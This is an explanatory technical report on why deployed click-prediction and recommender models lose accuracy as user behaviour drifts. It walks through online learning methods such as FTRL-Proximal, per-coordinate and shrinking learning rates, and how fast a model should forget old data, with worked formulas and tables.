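# Online learning as a remedy for performance decay when user behaviour changes

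## Why a deployed model loses accuracy when its users change

A predictive model is a function that uses known facts about a case, called inputs, to estimate an outcome that is not yet known. In an advertising system, the inputs might include a user's recent purchases, the hour of the day and the wording of an advertisement, and the outcome is whether the user clicks. Engineers build the model from training data, which are past cases with recorded inputs and outcomes. They adjust the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its estimates fit the recorded outcomes as closely as possible. They then deploy the model by connecting it to a live service, where it predicts the outcomes of new cases.

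A deployed model's accuracy depends on new cases resembling those it was trained on. When the model predicts what people do, that resemblance weakens over time. Shoppers switch to other products, listeners tire of a genre and borrowers lose their jobs, but a model with fixed parameters still reflects how people behaved during its training period.

Operators keep their models current by retraining, incremental updating or online learning. Retraining fits a model from scratch on a stored window of data, on a schedule or after an alarm. *TransAct* (2023), a paper on one component of the model that ranks Pinterest's home feed, reports that the image-sharing service retrained that model from scratch twice a week. Incremental updating continues training the existing model on new data only, in batches that cover anything from minutes to weeks, and usually takes less computation. The Russian technology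 company Yandex does something close to this. *X-split Argus* (Ploshkin, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) describes an ad-ranking model there that trains further every day on outcomes from the latest three days. Online learning updates the model continuously, as each new labelled example (a case whose outcome has become known) or very small batch arrives. *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) divides the cycle into predicting, diagnosing and updating. The model makes a prediction, the true outcome arrives some time later, and the algorithm uses the two to adjust the model.

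These methods differ most visibly in staleness, the time between the newest data a model has learned from and when it makes a prediction. Even Yandex's daily routine leaves a gap of one to two days, because data preparation, training and deployment take time.

### What changes in the data

Statisticians describe a stream of cases by its joint distribution, p(X, y), which gives the frequency of every combination of inputs X and outcome y. It splits into two factors:

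p(X, y) = p(X) · p(y | X)

Gama and colleagues define drift as any difference in the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes between two points in time. This distribution is the product of two factors. The first is the probability of each input. The second is the probability of each outcome given the inputs, which is what a predictive model estimates.

Covariate shift is a change in p(X) while p(y | X) stays the same. For example, a woman reads property news because she wants to buy a home. The news site hires a new editor and the style of the articles changes, but articles about homes for sale interest her as much as before. Concept drift is a change in p(y | X). It happens when the same reader buys a home and starts planning a holiday. She now clicks on articles about holiday lets, which she used to skip, and no longer clicks on those about homes for sale. This example is slightly shortened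 from Gama and colleagues.

Concept drift does more direct damage than covariate shift because what the model learned is no longer true. This can happen while the inputs look the same as before, so only new outcomes reveal it. Covariate shift does harm because a model's estimates are never right for every possible input. Accuracy falls when inputs that were rare in the training data, and that the model therefore handles badly, become common. There is also label shift, which *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) defines as a change in how often each outcome occurs while the inputs typical of each outcome stay the same.

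The term "concept drift" has no settled definition. *An overview of concept drift applications* (Žliobaitė, Pechenizkiy and Gama) uses it for any unexpected change in the data, and *CaDrift* (2026) still counts covariate shift as a "virtual" kind of concept drift. This report uses the narrower meaning, which excludes covariate shift.

### Sudden, gradual and recurring change

The pandemic is the standard example of sudden drift. In late February 2020, products related to COVID-19 took less than a week to fill the top ten Amazon search terms in several countries, according to the Benton Institute's *Our weird behavior during the pandemic is messing with AI models*, and the change disrupted models for inventory, fraud detection and marketing. A redesign of the service can have a similar effect. In March 2025 the Pew Research Center tracked nearly 69,000 Google searches by 900 American adults.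 Users clicked a standard result in 8% of the searches that showed an AI-written summary and in 15% of those that did not, according to The Decoder's *Pew finds that only 1 percent of users click a source link*. The two groups of searches probably differed in other ways too, so the summaries may not explain the whole gap. Still, a click model trained before the summaries were introduced would presumably predict too many clicks afterwards.

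In gradual drift, old and new behaviour coexist for a time. The property reader, for example, keeps going back to home listings for a few weeks after her purchase. Incremental drift is a series of small changes in one direction. In recurring drift, old behaviour returns, as with fashions or the rise in ice-cream sales every summer, which causes difficulty for any method that discards old data. Several kinds of change happen at once in music and podcast listening. *Efficient Dataset Selection for Continual Adaptation of Generative Recommenders* (2026) lists the seasons, the difference between commuting and listening at home, new releases and slow changes of taste. A single odd day is an outlier and needs no adaptation, though on the day it can look just like the start of a drift.

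New users and new items cause a further problem, because large recommenders represent each user, item or category with an embedding, a list of numbers that only training can set. *Enhancing Embedding Representation Stability in Recommendation Systems with Semantic ID* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that half of an initial set of ads in Meta's advertising system had gone after six days, and an equal number of new ones had arrived. There are far too many ads for each to have its own embedding, so a common design assigns them at random to a limited number of shared ones. A new ad therefore starts with an embedding shaped by unrelated and perhaps long-retired ads, which Zheng and colleagues call essentially random. For most ads, training also has little data with which to correct this, since the least-shown 94.4% share a quarter of all impressions (occasions on which a user is shown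 an ad).

### How to measure the loss

Evidence on decay often refers to AUC and calibration. AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random positive case, such as a click, above a random negative one. Random ranking gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A model is well calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often positive cases occur, so that about 5 in every 100 cases given a 5% probability turn out positive. AUC does not measure calibration, because doubling every prediction changes the probabilities but not their order.

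Log loss responds to both. For a predicted probability q, the penalty is −ln q if the event happens and −ln(1 − q) if it does not. A forecast of 90% costs 0.11 when the event follows and 2.30 when it fails to. Averages of this penalty are hard to compare across services, since rare events produce low values whatever the model, and so the advertising literature divides by what a trivial forecaster would score:

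NE = average log loss ÷ −[p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)]

Here NE is normalised entropy and p is the overall share of positive cases. Lower is better, and a model that predicts the average rate for every case scores 1. If 2% of impressions lead to a click and a model predicts 4% for each of them, its AUC is 0.5, the same as if it had predicted the correct 2%, but its NE is about 1.06 instead of 1.

*Long-History User Transformers for Real-Time Ad Ranking* (Ovchinnikov, Smirnov and colleagues, 2026), a second study from Yandex, gives the practical reason for preferring log loss to AUC in advertising. Auctions and budgets use predicted click rates directly, so a model that orders ads correctly but overstates every probability still costs money. Small changes in these measures can matter a good deal. The new Yandex ranker that Ploshkin and colleagues tested lowered normalised entropy by 0.81% on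 stored data, and the version that went live brought 2.96% more clicks in a seven-day A/B test (a live experiment that randomly assigns users to two versions of a system).

### How fast fixed models decay

*Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook* (2014) describes click models trained on one day of data and tested on each of the next six. Accuracy fell as the gap between training and testing grew. Training daily instead of weekly reduced normalised entropy, a measure of prediction error, by about 1%.

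"Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook" reports that fresher training data helped only slightly, far less than one valuable new input or a better choice of model. Combining decision trees with logistic regression (a simple formula that turns a weighted sum of inputs into a probability) beat either method alone by over 3%, and inputs that captured the history of the user or the ad mattered most. This ranking is a fair guide to what to work on first. It may not settle how much effort to put into freshness, because a better input is a one-time gain, whereas the loss from staleness returns after every update.

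Newer measurements cover longer periods. *Efficient Dataset Selection for Continual Adaptation of Generative Recommenders*, a study of music and podcast streams with authors at Spotify, trained a recommender on data up to January 2022 and did not update it afterwards. The study measured accuracy with NDCG@10, which is higher when the user's actual next choice is closer to the top of the model's ten best-ranked items. The model kept 97% of its initial score on test data reaching one week past the cut-off, 92% at one month, 88% at one year and 69% at three years. The loss in the first month was about twice the further loss over the rest of that year, so the daily rate of loss was not constant. The sample had only about 10,000 users for a catalogue of around 10 million tracks and podcasts, and part of the later decline may well come from items that did not exist in 2022.

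Some models fail much faster. *From Competition to Collaboration* (2026) includes a classifier that predicts engagement with questions on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums. The classifier's AUC fell from about 0.76 to below 0.45 within 52 weeks when it was trained only once, while a copy retrained every quarter on all the data to date stayed much steadier. If the old signals had only stopped being informative, the AUC would have settled near 0.5, which is chance level. The lower value suggests that the relationship between some signals and engagement had reversed, which is concept drift in the strict sense.

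Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) ran the broadest test of how general this decay is, in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*. They paired 32 datasets with four standard types of model and ran 20,000 simulated deployments per pair. In each, they trained the model on one year of data at a randomly chosen date and compared its later error with its error at the time of training. Of the 128 pairs, 91% deteriorated with age. Some models stayed accurate for several years, some worsened slowly, and others performed well for a long time and then failed abruptly. On one dataset, a neural network began to deteriorate after performing well for a year, while a penalised linear regression remained stable. In other cases the typical error hardly changed but the spread of errors widened, which an operator who tracks only the average would miss.

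Vela and colleagues conclude that ageing is distinct from drift, which can trigger it but not fully explain it. Their evidence for this distinction is weaker than their evidence that models age. They chose datasets whose target values showed no abrupt jumps, but the relation between inputs and outcome can change without a visible jump in either, and different models may rely on different parts of that relation. Their data also concern weather, hospital waiting times, flight delays and share prices, not user behaviour. The finding that models age unevenly is still useful for models of user behaviour. A model's age is a poor guide to its current accuracy, which has to be measured, and a rate of decay found for one model may not hold for another on the same data.

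### Stale parameters and stale inputs

A model's inputs can go out of date as well as its parameters, so a model with fixed parameters can still adapt in part if its inputs are fresh. Suppose a shopper who has never camped buys a tent on Monday morning. If the model takes in each user's latest actions, and its parameters already link tents with sleeping bags, it can recommend a sleeping bag by noon without an update. It cannot follow a change in the link itself, as when campers give up sleeping bags for quilts, and it has learned nothing about a product that went on sale yesterday. Which changes a model can follow without training also depends on its design. *Methodologies for Improving Modern Industrial Recommender Systems* (2023) points out that a user's recent interests are stored both in the list of latest items, which is an input, and in the user's embedding, which is a set of parameters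 and changes only with training.

A model loses accuracy when its inputs are out of date. *PinnerFormer* (2022), a Pinterest study, compares a user summary computed once and kept for two weeks with one recomputed from the user's latest actions. The older summary reduced accuracy by 13.9% for a model trained to predict the very next action and by 8.3% for one trained on a broader set of later actions, so a model trained to predict lasting interests is less affected by old inputs.

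Ovchinnikov and colleagues measured both kinds of staleness in one system by how much each reduced the log-loss gain that their model adds to Yandex's production ranker. User summaries that were five days old reduced the gain by 0.38 points, while a six-month-old copy of the model that computes the summaries reduced it by 3.40 points. They conclude that regular retraining matters much more than frequent refreshing of the summaries. However, the two ages are too far apart to compare directly. Averaged over each period, the reduction was about 0.08 points per day for the old summaries and about 0.02 for the old model. The advice makes more sense as a comparison of realistic risks, since Yandex recomputes every summary at least once a week anyway, while a model could go months without retraining.

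A model that receives users' latest actions as input still needs retraining. When Pinterest first fed users' real-time actions into its ranking model, the number of items that users saved from the home feed rose by 11%. Without retraining, the gain shrank over the following two weeks. Users tiring of a novelty might explain some of the decline, but novelty alone would not explain why a retrained version did noticeably better than the fixed one. *TransAct* interprets this to mean that real-time inputs make a model more sensitive to changes in behaviour, so it needs retraining more often.

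Ploshkin and colleagues provide the cleanest and most recent separation of the two effects. They froze the parameters of their ad-ranking model, kept refreshing every user's history, and tested the model with gaps of zero to four days after its last training data. Its lead over the production system, in normalised entropy, shrank roughly linearly by about 0.05 percentage points a day. Because this figure is relative to the production system's performance on each day, it may differ from the model's own loss of accuracy. The lead was largest with no gap, and they infer that more frequent or online updates could improve on their daily ones, though they report no trial of either.

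## How a model learns from each new example

Logistic regression shows most clearly how online learning adjusts a model after each outcome. In advertising most of its inputs are yes-or-no features, such as "the query contains the word tent" or "this is ad number 1341201". A feature that is present is active and has the value x = 1, and all the others have x = 0. The model holds one weight per feature, adds up the weights of the active features to get a score s, and converts the score to a probability:

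p = 1 / (1 + e^−s)

A score of 0 gives 50% and a score of −3 gives 4.7%.

For each impression the system predicts p, shows the ad and observes the outcome y, which is 1 for a click and 0 for no click. It then computes the gradient, which is the rate at which the log loss would rise if a given weight increased. For logistic regression the gradient for weight i is simply the prediction error times the input:

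g_i = (p − y) · x_i

Finally, the system moves each active weight against its gradient:

w_i ← w_i − η · g_i

The learning rate η sets how far one update moves the weights. This procedure is online gradient descent.

Suppose an impression has two active features with weights −3 and 0, and the learning rate is 0.1. The model predicts a 4.7% chance of a click. If the user clicks, the error is 0.047 − 1 = −0.953, so both weights rise by 0.095, to −2.905 and 0.095. The model would now predict about 5.7% for the same impression. If the user does not click, the error is 0.047, both weights fall by 0.005, and the prediction stays at 4.7% after rounding. One click therefore moves the weights about twenty times as far as one non-click. If the true click rate is 4.7%, there are about twenty non-clicks for every click, so the two effects cancel out.

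When two features are active in the same impression, both of their weights receive the same correction, although perhaps only one of them was wrong. Over time, the model corrects each weight separately, using impressions in which only one of the two features is active.

The loop takes little computation even for very large models. *Ad Click Prediction* (McMahan, Holt and colleagues, 2013) describes the model that Google used for search ads at the time. It had billions of weights, but a typical impression activated only hundreds of features, and the system needed to process each example only once. Google saved further computation by training on every query that led to a click and only a fraction r of the rest. To keep predictions unbiased, it multiplied the loss on the retained non-click queries by 1/r, which enlarges their gradients by the same factor. With r = 0.1, the non-click in the example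 above would lower each weight by 0.047 instead of 0.005. *On the Factory Floor* (Anil, Gadanho and colleagues, 2022), a later Google paper, warns against very small sampling rates because the large multipliers can make the model unstable.

### FTRL-Proximal: keeping most weights at zero

In some of Google's models, half of all features occurred only once in a training set of billions of examples. The weight for such a feature contributes almost nothing but takes up memory in every data centre that holds a copy of the model. The usual remedy is an L1 penalty, which adds λ1·|w_i| to the loss so that zero is the best value for a weight supported by little evidence. Online gradient descent applies this penalty badly because its steps move a weight back and forth across zero and almost never land exactly on it.

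Google's algorithm, FTRL-Proximal ("follow the proximally regularised leader"), gets around this by storing two other numbers for each feature and computing the weight from them when needed. One is n_i, the sum of the squared gradients so far. The other is z_i, the sum of the gradients themselves plus a correction for changes in the learning rate. Both start at zero. When feature i is active, its weight is

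w_i = 0, if |z_i| ≤ λ1

w_i = −(z_i − sgn(z_i)·λ1) / ((β + √n_i)/α + λ2), otherwise

Here sgn(z_i) is the sign of z_i, λ2 is the strength of a second penalty that discourages large weights, and α and β control the learning rate. Once the outcome is known, the algorithm computes the gradient g_i as before and updates the stored numbers:

σ_i = (√(n_i + g_i²) − √n_i) / α

z_i ← z_i + g_i − σ_i·w_i

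n_i ← n_i + g_i²

The penalty λ1 keeps a feature's weight at exactly zero until the evidence accumulated in z exceeds λ1 in absolute value. For example, with α = 0.1, β = 1, λ1 = 1 and λ2 = 0, if a user clicks on an impression that contains a new feature and has a predicted click rate of 4.7%, z becomes −0.953 and the feature's weight stays at zero. A second click at the same predicted rate brings z to −1.905 and n to 1.815, and the weight becomes 0.039. Without the penalties, the algorithm produces the same weights as online gradient descent.

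McMahan and colleagues compared FTRL-Proximal with a simpler rule that ignores a feature until it has appeared a set number of times. When they tuned the rule to match FTRL-Proximal's accuracy, it produced more than three times as many non-zero weights. On a smaller dataset, another algorithm, FOBOS, matched FTRL-Proximal's accuracy but needed 38% more non-zero weights.

### A separate learning rate for each weight

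The standard theoretical choice is a single learning rate that falls with the square root of the number of examples. This works poorly when some features are far more common than others. In slides for the Google paper, McMahan and colleagues imagine a model that learns from a million English queries in the United States and a hundred Icelandic queries in Iceland, with no features in common. Separate models would end with rates of roughly 1/√1,000,000 = 0.001 and 1/√100 = 0.1. In a combined model, a low rate would leave the Icelandic weights far from their best values, and a high one would make the American weights swing wildly.

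Google's solution was a per-coordinate learning rate, which is a separate rate for each weight:

η_i = α / (β + √(sum of squared gradients for weight i))

Each weight's learning rate falls only when its own feature appears, and it falls fastest when the errors are large. The rate depends on the weight's sum of squared gradients, which FTRL-Proximal already stores as n_i. McMahan and colleagues compared per-coordinate rates with a single global rate in two otherwise identical models, tuning the learning-rate parameter α separately for each. Per-coordinate rates cut AucLoss (1 − AUC) by 11.2%, and Google considered even a 1% reduction large. A cut of 11.2% would raise an AUC of 0.80 to about 0.82.

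*Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook* compared five learning-rate schedules. Facebook's model combined decision trees with a logistic regression that learned online and used the trees' outputs as its features. In the formulas below, n_i is the number of examples so far in which feature i has appeared, and t is the total number of examples so far.

| Schedule | Learning rate | Result |
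|---|---|---|
| Per-coordinate | α / (β + √(sum of squared gradients)) | Best |
| Per-weight square root | α / √n_i | Slightly worse |
| Constant | α | Slightly worse |
| Global | α / √t | Much worse |
| Per-weight | α / n_i | Worst |

The best learning-rate schedule gave a normalised entropy almost 5% lower than the worst. *Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook* attributes the failure of the global schedule to the imbalance between common and rare features. The per-weight schedule corrects that imbalance but lowers every rate so fast that learning effectively stops before the weights are right. A constant rate performed almost as well as the best schedule, even though it ignores the imbalance.

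Microsoft's search engine Bing arrived at individual learning rates by a different route. Graepel, Quiñonero Candela and colleagues (2010), in *Web-Scale Bayesian Click-Through Rate Prediction for Sponsored Search Advertising*, describe adPredictor, which won an internal competition and replaced Bing's previous click model in 2009. For each weight it stores a mean μ_i, the current best estimate, and a variance v_i, which expresses how uncertain that estimate is. The predicted click probability is

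p = Φ( Σμ_i / √(b² + Σv_i) )

The sums run over the active features, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and b is a fixed noise level. Uncertain weights pull the prediction towards 50%. After each outcome, a weight's mean moves in proportion to its variance, and moves further if the outcome was surprising. The variance then shrinks, so a weight already based on a lot of evidence moves less.

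The variances also indicate how far to trust a prediction. *Click Prediction with adPredictor at Microsoft Advertising* (Quiñonero Candela, Graepel and colleagues, 2010) compares an ad that has 3 clicks from 12 impressions with one that has 30 from 100. The second has the higher average, but the first has had so few impressions that it could easily turn out to be better. This is a reason to show the first ad more often, to learn its true click rate.

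Facebook tested a Bayesian model of this kind against logistic regression with per-coordinate learning rates. The Bayesian model's normalised entropy was only 0.18% lower, and it needed twice the memory for prediction because it stores two numbers per weight instead of one. The small gap is unsurprising because the two update rules are similar. McMahan and colleagues at Google found that learning rates could also serve as a rough measure of confidence. Adding up the rates of the active features gives a limit on how far one more example could move the score. In their tests, this limit tracked the size of prediction errors about as well as a method that trains 32 models on random subsamples and needs much more computation.

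### When the learning rate has shrunk too far

A per-coordinate learning rate can only fall. This helps while a weight is settling, but it slows the model's adaptation if users then change their behaviour.

Take a feature that is always the only active one, and suppose its weight has learned from 10,000 impressions with a 5% click rate. McMahan and colleagues give a shortcut for the sum of squared gradients. For a feature with P clicks and N non-clicks, the sum is roughly PN/(P + N), if the model has already learned the right click rate. In this case it is 500 × 9,500 / 10,000 = 475. With α = 0.1 and β = 1, the learning rate has fallen from 0.1 to

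0.1 / (1 + √475) ≈ 0.004

If the click rate now doubles from 5% to 10%, the prediction will take about 3,000 more impressions on average to get halfway, to 7.5%. At the original learning rate of 0.1, it would take about 120.

However, a high learning rate lets chance clicks move the prediction even when behaviour is stable. Around a steady click rate p, each update on average corrects a fraction η·p(1 − p) of the weight's error and adds random noise with variance η²·p(1 − p). These effects balance when the weight's variance is about η/2. The following table applies this to the example and includes a learning-rate floor of 0.02, which the shrinking rate would reach after about 340 impressions.

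| Rule | Rate after 10,000 impressions | Impressions needed to get halfway from 5% to 10% | Typical error if the click rate stays at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinking rate | 0.004 | 3,000 | 0.2 percentage points |
| Shrinking rate with a floor of 0.02 | 0.02 | 590 | 0.5 percentage points |
| Constant rate of 0.1 | 0.1 | 120 | 1.1 percentage points |

A minimum learning rate keeps the benefit of per-feature rates for rare features and limits how slowly the model learns about common ones. A constant rate is simpler, but it applies equally to new and familiar features. The best setting depends on how fast user behaviour changes.

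The theory behind the per-coordinate formula does not rule out this problem. McMahan and colleagues show that the formula comes close to the best possible guarantee on regret, the learner's total loss minus that of the best fixed set of weights. But the guarantee covers only schedules that never raise the learning rate. If behaviour changes, every fixed set of weights may predict badly, and so may a learner that matches the best of them.

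Very small steps can also be lost to rounding. Google stored each weight in 16 bits, with a gap of about 0.00012 between neighbouring values. At a learning rate of 0.004, a non-click when the predicted click probability is 5% moves a weight by about 0.0002. At still lower rates, conventional rounding would discard many steps. Google instead rounded up or down at random, with probabilities that make the average correct, and measured no loss of accuracy compared with 64-bit weights.

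Machine-learning engineers often use AdaGrad, a general-purpose method whose learning rate has nearly the same formula as Google's. The lecture note *Machine Learning* (2025) calls its steadily falling rate a major disadvantage, because learning may end too early. Adam, a popular alternative, replaces AdaGrad's sum of squared gradients with a decaying average, in which old gradients gradually lose their influence. According to *On Design Principles for Private Adaptive Optimizers* (2025), this lets Adam respond when gradients change in size, and makes it behave more like a method with a constant learning rate. Engineers can also use a schedule in which the learning rate levels off at a chosen value. *Efficient Hyperparameter Search for Non-Stationary Model Training* (2025) varies this final rate, among other settings, for click models on Criteo 1TB, a large public advertising dataset in chronological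 order.

Other methods let the rate rise again. Polyak's rule makes the step larger when the current loss is high relative to the gradient, so a sudden run of bad predictions speeds up learning. *Non-Stationary Online Structured Prediction with Surrogate Losses* (2025) tested a variant on artificial streams of 10,000 examples in which the correct labels flipped at intervals. With 10 flips, the Polyak-style rate did best, followed by AdaGrad and then a constant rate. The Polyak-style rate's lead was larger with 100 flips. A constant rate therefore does not always beat a shrinking one under drift, although the constant in this test came from a theoretical formula, and one tuned to the stream might have done better.

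IDBD, an older method, learns a separate step size for each weight from the stream. It raises the step size when successive corrections point in the same direction and lowers it when they alternate. *Learning to Forget* (2026) tested it on an artificial task with 20 inputs, some of them irrelevant, and a target that kept changing. IDBD reduced the step sizes for the irrelevant inputs towards zero and had a much lower error than gradient descent with one step size for all weights. The task was designed to reward this ability, so an operator would probably see a smaller improvement.

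The best evidence for shrinking learning rates comes from Google's production search-ads model, where Anil and colleagues report that AdaGrad works well in online training, especially after they tune the starting value of its sum of squared gradients. It did better than schedules that lower the rate towards a fixed end date, which suit training on a finite dataset but not training that may continue indefinitely. They do not show that AdaGrad would beat a constant rate or one with a minimum. Google's setting may also make it less likely that rates become too small. New ads and queries add weights whose rates have not yet fallen, and Google limits training to more recent data, so a new version of the model does not start with rates already lowered by its whole history.

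Outside advertising, *How Evaluation Choices Shape the Measured Benefit of Online Adaptation* (2026) examined learning rates across 360 combinations of forecasting task and method. Models could use higher learning rates on streams with much drift and little noise, which fits the trade-off in the table above.

### Neural networks with embeddings

Most large recommenders and ad rankers are now neural networks, but the loop is the same. The network looks up an embedding for each active category, such as the user, the ad and the query words, and passes these lists of numbers through several layers to produce a score s. For log loss, the gradient for any parameter θ anywhere in the network is

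g = (p − y) · (change in s per unit change in θ)

In logistic regression, the second factor is the input x_i. In a neural network, it depends on the other parameters, and the system computes it by working backwards through the layers. Real systems average the gradients over a batch of examples before each update, and at Google a batch can contain millions of examples.

An update affects some parts of the network much more than others. The layers that combine the embeddings take part in every prediction, so every batch changes them. An embedding table has one row per category, and a batch changes only the rows whose categories appear in it. *Two-dimensional Sparse Parallelism for Large Scale Deep Learning Recommendation Model Training* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) cites an ad model at Meta with up to 3.2 trillion parameters, more than 98% of them in embedding tables. Any one update leaves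 almost all of such a model unchanged. If a listener does not open the app for a month, that listener's row stays the same for that month, even if the rest of the model is current.

Storing a sum of squared gradients for every parameter would double the size of these tables. Meta therefore uses row-wise AdaGrad, which keeps one number per row:

η_row = η / (√v_row + ε)

Here v_row is the sum, over all updates so far, of the squared length of the row's gradient, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A row of 64 numbers thus needs one extra number instead of 64. The learning rate still only falls, which is a problem for the shared embeddings described in the previous section. A new ad that takes over the row of retired ads starts with their embedding and their reduced learning rate, when its embedding needs to change most.

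Learning rates can also shrink by accident. Zhang and colleagues sped up training by dividing the processors into groups, each with its own copy of the embedding tables and its own share of every batch. Accuracy dropped significantly in early tests. Each group averaged its gradients over fewer examples, so the gradients were noisier and their squares tended to be larger. The sums of squared gradients therefore grew faster, which made the learning rates fall faster. Dividing each sum by a constant when computing the rate restored the accuracy.

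### Numerical inputs whose distribution moves

An embedding table needs a fixed set of categories, which numbers such as a price or a user's recent click count lack. Engineers often solve this by sorting the values into bins that hold equal numbers of cases and giving each bin an embedding. The bins go out of date as the values change. Suppose the third bin covers prices from €20 to €30. After a period of inflation, engineers recompute the boundaries, and the third bin now covers €25 to €38. Its embedding still reflects the old range, so the model treats a price of €35 as if it were between €20 and €30 until further training corrects the embedding. The covariate shift in prices has thus led to a change in the relation between the model's inputs, which are the bins, and the outcome.

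*Distribution-Aware End-to-End Embedding for Streaming Numerical Features* (Liu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) presents a method from the Chinese technology company Tencent that updates the boundaries during training. For each numerical feature, the method keeps a random sample, or reservoir, of m past values, with m = 100,000 in the experiments. Once the reservoir is full, the t-th value to arrive enters it with probability m/t and replaces a random member, so every value seen so far has the same chance of being in the sample. Replacements become rare as t grows, so the method calculates how many values to skip before the next replacement. This cut the number of random draws to about 3–4% of the original on two features of a public dataset.

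The model uses the reservoir to turn each value into its rank. With ten bins, a price higher than 34% of past prices becomes the list 1, 1, 1, 0.4, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0. The model uses these numbers as weights to sum ten learned embeddings, so a small change in price produces a small change in the result, even at a bin boundary. Categorical inputs also adjust the weights, since the same price can be cheap in one product category and expensive in another.

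An earlier method, DAE, estimated the bin boundaries by averaging those of successive batches. This works only if all batches resemble each other, a limitation that a reservoir avoids. Suppose prices rise steadily from 0 to 100 over ten batches, so that the first batch runs from 0 to 10 and the last from 90 to 100. Averaging the ten 90th percentiles gives 54, but the 90th percentile of all the prices is 90.

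The new method reached an AUC of 0.7594 on Tencent's data with the simplest of six network designs, compared with 0.7574 for the best rival and 0.7556 for fixed bins with equal numbers of cases. In a seven-day A/B test on a platform with hundreds of millions of daily users, it raised average revenue per user by 2.307% over the existing system with hand-set bins. The moving boundaries probably account for only part of that gain, because the new method also introduced the smooth transitions and the adjustment for context.

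The reservoir itself adapts slowly, since it gives a value from a year ago the same weight as one from this morning. This may do little harm in the two public datasets that Liu and colleagues examined, where the distributions fluctuate and show periodic patterns. A lasting trend is harder to track. In the example of rising prices, the reservoir correctly estimates the 90th percentile of all past prices as 90, but by then every current price is above 90 and falls into the top bin.

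## How fast to forget old data

Each update to an online learner overwrites a little of what it learned before, and the learning rate sets how long its memory lasts. The previous section's table of learning rates showed that after a single jump in click rate, a learner with a long memory adapts slowly, while one with a short memory reacts to chance clicks. When the click rate keeps changing, a short calculation can find the best memory length.

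### Lag and noise in a drifting click rate

Suppose a system tracks a single click rate. After each impression it moves its estimate p a fixed fraction a of the way towards the outcome y, which is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise:

p ← p + a · (y − p)

The true click rate c takes a small random step between impressions, equally likely to be up or down, with variance q. Each outcome differs from c by chance, with variance r = c(1 − c). For a click rate of 5%, r is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475.

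Let E be the average squared gap between p and c just before an outcome arrives. The update shrinks the gap by the factor 1 − a, which multiplies E by (1 − a)², and it lets in a fraction a of the noise, which adds a²r. The next step of the true rate adds q. Once the error has settled, E is the same before and after this cycle:

E = (1 − a)² · E + a² · r + q

For small a, (1 − a)² is close to 1 − 2a, which gives

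E ≈ a·r/2 + q/(2a)

The term a·r/2 is the error from noise, which grows with the step, and q/(2a) is the error from lag, which shrinks as the step grows. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, at a = √(q/r), and E is then √(q·r). Vlaski, Rizk and Sayed (2020), in *Tracking Performance of Online Stochastic Learners*, derive a bound of the same form for linear models with many inputs. The bound reduces to this formula when there is one input that always equals 1.

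For example, an ad with 2,500 impressions a day might have a true click rate that typically moves by 0.5 percentage points in a day. Random steps partly cancel, so n of them typically add up to √n times the size of one. A single step is therefore 0.005/√2,500 = 0.0001, and q is its square, 0.00000001. The best a is about 0.00046. Its reciprocal, about 2,200 impressions, is a natural measure of memory. The typical error √E is about 0.5 percentage points.

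| Step a | Memory (1/a) | Typical error from noise alone | Typical error from lag alone | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 10,000 impressions | 0.15 points | 0.71 points | 0.72 points |
| 0.00046 | 2,200 impressions | 0.33 points | 0.33 points | 0.47 points |
| 0.002 | 500 impressions | 0.69 points | 0.16 points | 0.71 points |
| 0.01 | 100 impressions | 1.54 points | 0.07 points | 1.54 points |

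The step size a only needs to be roughly right. A step twice or half the best size raises the typical error by only 12%, though one ten times too large or too small more than doubles it. In the logistic regression of the previous section, a learning rate η moves the predicted probability by roughly η·p(1 − p) times the prediction error, so the best a corresponds to η of about 0.01. That is between the 0.004 that the shrinking schedule had reached and the floor of 0.02.

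The best memory length also depends on how often a feature appears. For an ad that gets 250,000 impressions a day and drifts by the same 0.5 points daily, it is about 22,000 impressions, or two hours of traffic. For an ad with the same drift but only 25 impressions a day, it is about 220 impressions, or nearly nine days of traffic. This supports using a separate learning rate for each feature, but not rates that can only fall.

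Constantly updating an estimate does not always make it more accurate than leaving it alone. Suppose an operator knew the true click rate at one moment and froze the estimate there. After n impressions the frozen estimate has missed n random steps, so its squared error is n·q. This reaches the tracker's settled squared error of √(q·r) when n = √(r/q), which is again about 2,200 impressions. The frozen estimate is more accurate until then, or for about 1,700 impressions if the tracker starts from the same perfect estimate. After 10,000 impressions, or four days, the frozen estimate is typically wrong by 1.0 point and the tracker still by about 0.5.

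The comparison favours the frozen estimate by giving it a perfect starting point, which past clicks on this ad cannot supply. Under random drift of this kind, no other weighting of past outcomes is noticeably more accurate than the tracker with the best step. A frozen copy of the tracker starts out no more accurate than the live one, and its typical error rises from 0.47 to 0.66 points over the first 2,200 impressions. A retrained model may start with a smaller error because it can draw on many users and ads. If it does, online learning helps only when the model stays in service long enough for drift to erase that advantage.

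Drift in one direction is harder to follow than random drift. Suppose the click rate rises steadily by 0.5 points a day, or 0.000002 per impression. Each impression corrects the estimate by a times the gap. The estimate falls behind until this correction equals the rise per impression, so the gap settles at 0.000002/a. With a memory of 10,000 impressions, the lag is 2 points, against 0.7 points for random movement of the same daily size. In the bounds Vlaski and colleagues derive, the squared error from lag likewise grows with 1/a² under one-way drift, but only with 1/a when the steps average zero.

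Cutler, Drusvyatskiy and Harchaoui (2021), in *Stochastic Optimization under Distributional Drift*, cover drift in any direction and also account for the error left over from a poor starting point. When drift is small compared with noise, their best constant step is proportional to the cube root of (drift variance / noise variance). A learner that uses this small step from the beginning takes needlessly long to get near the right weights, so they start with a larger step and repeatedly move it halfway towards the best constant one. This supports lowering the learning rate to a floor and keeping it there, at least for losses with a single, well-defined minimum, which their proof requires.

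### Constant steps, forgetting factors and windows

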